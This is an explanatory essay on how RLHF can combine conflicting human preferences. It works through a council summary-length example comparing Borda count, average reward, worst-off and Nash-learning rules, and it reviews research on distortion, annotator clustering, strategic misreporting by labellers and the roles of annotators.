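Suppose the council's residents fall into three groups, which value short, medium and long summaries as follows. Specialists prefer the long summary, then the short one, then the medium one.

| Group | Share | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 40% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| General readers | 35% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Specialists | 25% | 3 | 0 | 4 |

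If people always choose the summary they value more, short beats medium by 65 to 35, medium beats long by 75 to 25, and long beats short by 60 to 40. The majorities go round in a circle, although each person's ranking is consistent. Four rules give four different results:

- Borda count averages the win rates. Short gets (65 + 40)/2 = 52.5%, medium (35 + 75)/2 = 55% and long (25 + 60)/2 = 42.5%, so medium wins.
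- Average reward weights each value by the group's share. Short gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.75, medium gets 3.75 and long gets 4, so short wins.
- The worst-off rule looks at the group that gains least. That group gets 0 from short, 0 from medium and 4 from long, so long wins.
- Majority comparison between policies looks for a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average. Here it is 50% short, 20% medium and 30% long.

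That mixture ties with a policy that always gives the short summary. It gives medium 20% of the time, which loses to short by 30 points, and long 30% of the time, which beats short by 20 points, so its average margin is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0. The mixture also ties with always giving medium and with always giving long. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. A chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times can use a lottery, though one makes little sense for a single web page.

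### Average reward and the information it requires

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that average reward is the right target for a single policy. The argument starts from the fact that Bradley-Terry choices reveal only the differences between a person's scores. Adding 5 to every score of the general readers and specialists would change nobody's choices. All three averages would rise by 3 and keep their order. But the worst-off group would get 5 from the short and medium summaries and still only 4 from the long one, so the long summary would drop from first place to last in a ranking by the worst-off group's score.

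Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem. This rules out both the worst-off rule and the rule that multiplies everyone's utilities together. They treat equal weight for each person as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more. The result shows that comparisons can't supply the common zero point that the worst-off rule needs, not that the rule is unfair. Developers who wanted to use it would have to get the zero point another way, such as by asking people how bad an answer would be for them.

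Average reward still requires a common scale for the strength of preferences. If the short summary were worth 8 to hurried readers instead of 10, its average would be 3.95, below the long summary's, even though every reader would still make the same choices. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to any continuous model of noisy choice. They show that with at least two answers and two types of user, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

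Their own example also concerns summaries. It has three equally common types of user. The first values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long each average 1.33, and medium averages 1. Medium's value minus short's is +1, −3 and +1 for the three types, so under the Bradley-Terry formula medium beats short 73%, 5% and 73% of the time, or 50.3% on average. Standard training ranks medium first, though no type strongly wants it. If everyone had the average difference of −0.33, medium would beat short only 42% of the time.

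A small amount of annotator information can reduce this error. Developers need to know only that the same person made two particular choices, not who that person was. A second model learns from such linked choices how one person's judgements go together, which gives an estimate of how much the score difference Δ varies between people. The corrected prediction is

P(medium over short) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ),

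where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, σ″ is its second derivative and Δ̄ is the average difference. In the example, the variance is 3.56 and the correction raises the prediction from 42% to 49%, most of the way to the true 50.3%. Training with the corrected formula can therefore attribute medium's wins to disagreement instead of raising its score. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured the compromise answers, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward.

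Richer data can recover the average exactly. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that all three choose medium, rather than all three choosing short, are

e^(+1) × e^(−3) × e^(+1) = e^(−1).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by three gives the average difference, −0.33. But all three would agree on only about 9% of such pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which people disagree.

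They tested the unanimous method on Anthropic's comparisons, relabelled by three simulated types who preferred different lengths. Its reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For policies trained directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. The researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until all three agreed, so the improvement would require many more judgements in practice. To reduce the number of judgements needed, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the comparisons accordingly. This alternative uses all the data but requires developers to know the types and store several models.

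Average reward also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on which answers people happened to compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated group preferences for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and varied how often each response option appeared in comparisons. These changes could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to alter the ranking.

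### Distortion and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues measure how far a combining rule falls short of the best outcome by its distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule obtains. In the council example, distortion is 4.75/3.75, or 1.27, for Borda count and 4.75/4.325, or 1.10, for the lottery. The distortion of a training method is the largest such ratio over all possible populations.

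Their bounds assume unlimited comparisons and utilities between 0 and 1. Each person chooses *x* over *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s(u(x) − u(y)))), where *s* measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. At *s* = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. The bounds depend on

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about *s*/2 when *s* is large.

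| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | At least about *s* for large *s*, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with *s* |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

Nash learning trains a language model using majority comparisons between policies. At *s* = 5, D is 2.53, so Nash learning is guaranteed at least 39% of the best possible average utility. The guarantee for standard training is only 16%, even with no limit on drift.

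The proof for Nash learning is short. Gölz and colleagues draw straight lines above and below the S-shaped choice curve. If U is average utility, the upper line gives

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ s [U(x)/4 − ℓ U(y)],

where ℓ = (1/(1 + e^(−s)) − ½)/s. By construction, the Nash policy wins at least half of its contests against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. With the Nash policy as *x* and the best policy as *y*, the left side can't be negative, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. Standard training picks an answer that does well against the whole field but may lose to the best one. The proof for that method therefore applies the lines twice, which gives D².

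These are worst-case bounds, and the exponential one applies only when the mix of answers people compare is very different from the mix the original model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when drift is limited and the two mixes match.

A good guarantee for average utility doesn't protect a minority either. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery always chooses an answer that beats every other by majority. In the Pell Grant example, a model trained by Nash learning with no limit on drift would therefore never mention the grant. Average reward would favour mentioning it, but a developer would first need to find out how much low-income students gain from it.

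*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the method for language models. Its preference model predicts which of two answers people will prefer without first scoring each one, so it can represent circular majorities. The policy then competes against a blend of itself and its initial version. The paper tests this on text summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simpler form of self-play can be unstable. The paper adds a stabilising step, proves that the new method converges with high probability, and applies it to large language models.

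### Worst-off groups and clusters of annotators

An earlier proposal, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), gives priority to the worst-off group. It sorts annotators into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its members' data, and repeating until the assignments settle. At each step of policy training, it finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward and trains the policy towards that cluster's preferences. This is cautious in a similar way to low-quantile scoring, but here the developer knows which group would lose.

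The experiments simulated two groups of users, with GPT-4 making the choices for both. As one group came to make up most of the data, a single reward model stopped predicting the other group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with its original version on 50 prompts, for three pairs of groups. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio, the trained model beat the original 54% to 56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% to 46% by the minority's. With the worst-off rule, it won 54.5% to 60% of the time by the standards of all six groups. The samples are small, with a standard error of about seven points for each win rate, but the minority did better under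 this rule in all three pairs. The majority lost nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how much one group would lose under the rule when that is the only way for another to gain.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many clusters to group people into. More clusters fit people's preferences more closely but leave less data for each reward model. The researchers tested this on summaries judged by five human annotators, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B, separate models for two clusters or for each individual predicted choices better than one shared model.

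Park and colleagues also describe a family of rules between average reward and the worst-off rule:

R = (1/α) log [average over people of e^(αr)].

As α approaches zero, R becomes the average, and as α becomes very negative, R approaches the lowest individual reward. In the council example, the long summary scores 4 for every α because everyone values it equally. The short summary scores 4.27 at α = −0.05 and 3.82 at α = −0.1, so a slight increase in concern for the worst-off changes the choice from the short summary to the long one. The developer has to set α, and comparisons alone can't determine it.

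Later work has looked for alternatives to clustering people and to optimizing for the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) cites practical limitations of the worst-off method and proposes mixing preferences by post-processing. Halpern and colleagues skip clustering and instead fit a small set of reward models whose combined rankings match the observed split in preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B, models with about 60% of the total weight should rank A above B. The system can then offer several answers, let the user choose a policy, or draw one at random.

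### Manipulating each rule

Every rule in the council example gives some group a reason to lie.

| Rule | Information it needs | A lie that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Pooled comparisons | A quarter of hurried readers rank medium last, and short wins |
| Average reward | Strength of preference on a common scale | General readers value medium at 10 instead of 5, and medium wins |
| Worst-off rule | Each group's level of utility on a common scale | Hurried readers value long at −1 instead of 4, and the rule stops always choosing long |
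| Majority comparison | Pooled comparisons of every pair | Specialists claim to prefer short to long, and short always wins |

The specialists' lie raises their expected utility from 2.7 to 3, but they would have to know roughly how everyone else will vote. The worst-off rule is easier to exploit. In an example from Park and colleagues, labellers report how they would divide 100% between two answers. One labeller honestly reports 60–40 and all the others report 20–80. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20 and 40, and rescales them to 33–67. If the first labeller reports 87–13 instead, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, which rescale to the 60–40 split that labeller wanted. This works no matter how many other labellers there are.

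Park and colleagues propose charging each labeller for the loss that their reported preferences impose on everyone else, which makes honesty the best strategy in their model. They suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or a company by adjusting payments. Such a contract would be unusual for annotation work, and measuring the loss requires assumptions about how much people mind a result that differs from their own view.

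### Three views of what annotators are for

The choice of rule also depends on why annotators' judgements should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the people whom the system affects.

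Coyne sees the extension view in the InstructGPT work of Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They selected labellers partly for agreement with the researchers. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as treating the workers as sources of evidence. An example of authority is "jury learning", in which a developer openly decides which groups should determine a verdict, and in what proportions.

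On the extension view, a labeller who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, so majority voting or a correction from the designers is appropriate. On the evidence view, whether majority voting helps depends on how accurate the labellers are. If 11 people judge a factual question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, as laypeople might be on a difficult medical question, the majority is right 25% of the time. Adding more laypeople would make the result worse, so the developer should give experts more weight or ask only experts.

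Using preferences as evidence of a community's opinion requires a representative sample and a record of how it split. A 60–40 split should be reported as such, not reduced to "yes". On the authority view, the sample should also be representative, but its members are making a decision. Majority rule is a common default, although fairness may require giving more weight to a minority that would otherwise always lose. Coyne classes a method that prioritizes the groups with the worst results under the authority view, because its designers defend it as equal treatment rather than as a more accurate estimate.

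Coyne recommends dividing annotation by the kind of question and gives these examples:

| Question | Example | Role of annotators | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Excited or neutral tone | Extension | Follow the designers' preference |
| Factual accuracy | Whether a medication dose is correct | Evidence about facts | Combine judgements, favouring expertise |
| Offensiveness | Repeating offensive words from popular music | Evidence about a community | Keep the split |
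| Political controversy | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer | Authority | Let a representative group decide |

Coyne leaves style to designers mainly because companies have a right to decide their products' style. Designers would then settle a large share of disagreements, since length and detail were the most common source of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues studied. Companies may have the right to choose one style for everybody, but each user would still be better off with a style that suited them.

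Mixing the views can defeat the purpose of collecting judgements. A developer who wants to represent the public but removes annotators for disagreeing with the designers will end up with the designers' opinions. Coyne warns that such a developer could also shift responsibility for harmful answers to "the public" while keeping control. Separate procedures for each kind of question would avoid some of these problems but cost more. Coyne points out that someone would still have to decide, on one of the same three grounds, how much each kind should count in the final reward.

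### A shared standard for facts and safety

How strongly people prefer an answer has no bearing on whether the dose it gives is correct. If 30% of labellers preferred an answer with the wrong dose, a system that reproduced the spread of opinion would give the wrong dose 30% of the time. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better than personalised ones where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can reinforce what people already believe.

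Some of the people whose safety is at risk are neither users nor annotators. If someone asks for help to harm a neighbour, averaging users' preferences leaves the neighbour out. The worst-off rule could do worse, because a group that wanted dangerous instructions would benefit least from a policy that refused, and training would then move towards that group's preferences.

The case for a shared standard is weaker when people disagree about what counts as harm. Communities differ on which words are offensive, and a company that sets one rule for all of them in the name of safety is imposing its own view. Even a clear factual standard doesn't settle many questions, such as how much detail a patient or a nurse needs.

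One option is to reject answers that fail the shared standard and apply a combining rule only to the rest. If the council's short summary leaves out a warning about contaminated water, the council should reject it, however much hurried readers like it. Between the other two, Borda count and majority comparison favour the medium summary, which wins 75% of comparisons, while average reward and the worst-off rule favour the long one. The council therefore still has to choose a rule.
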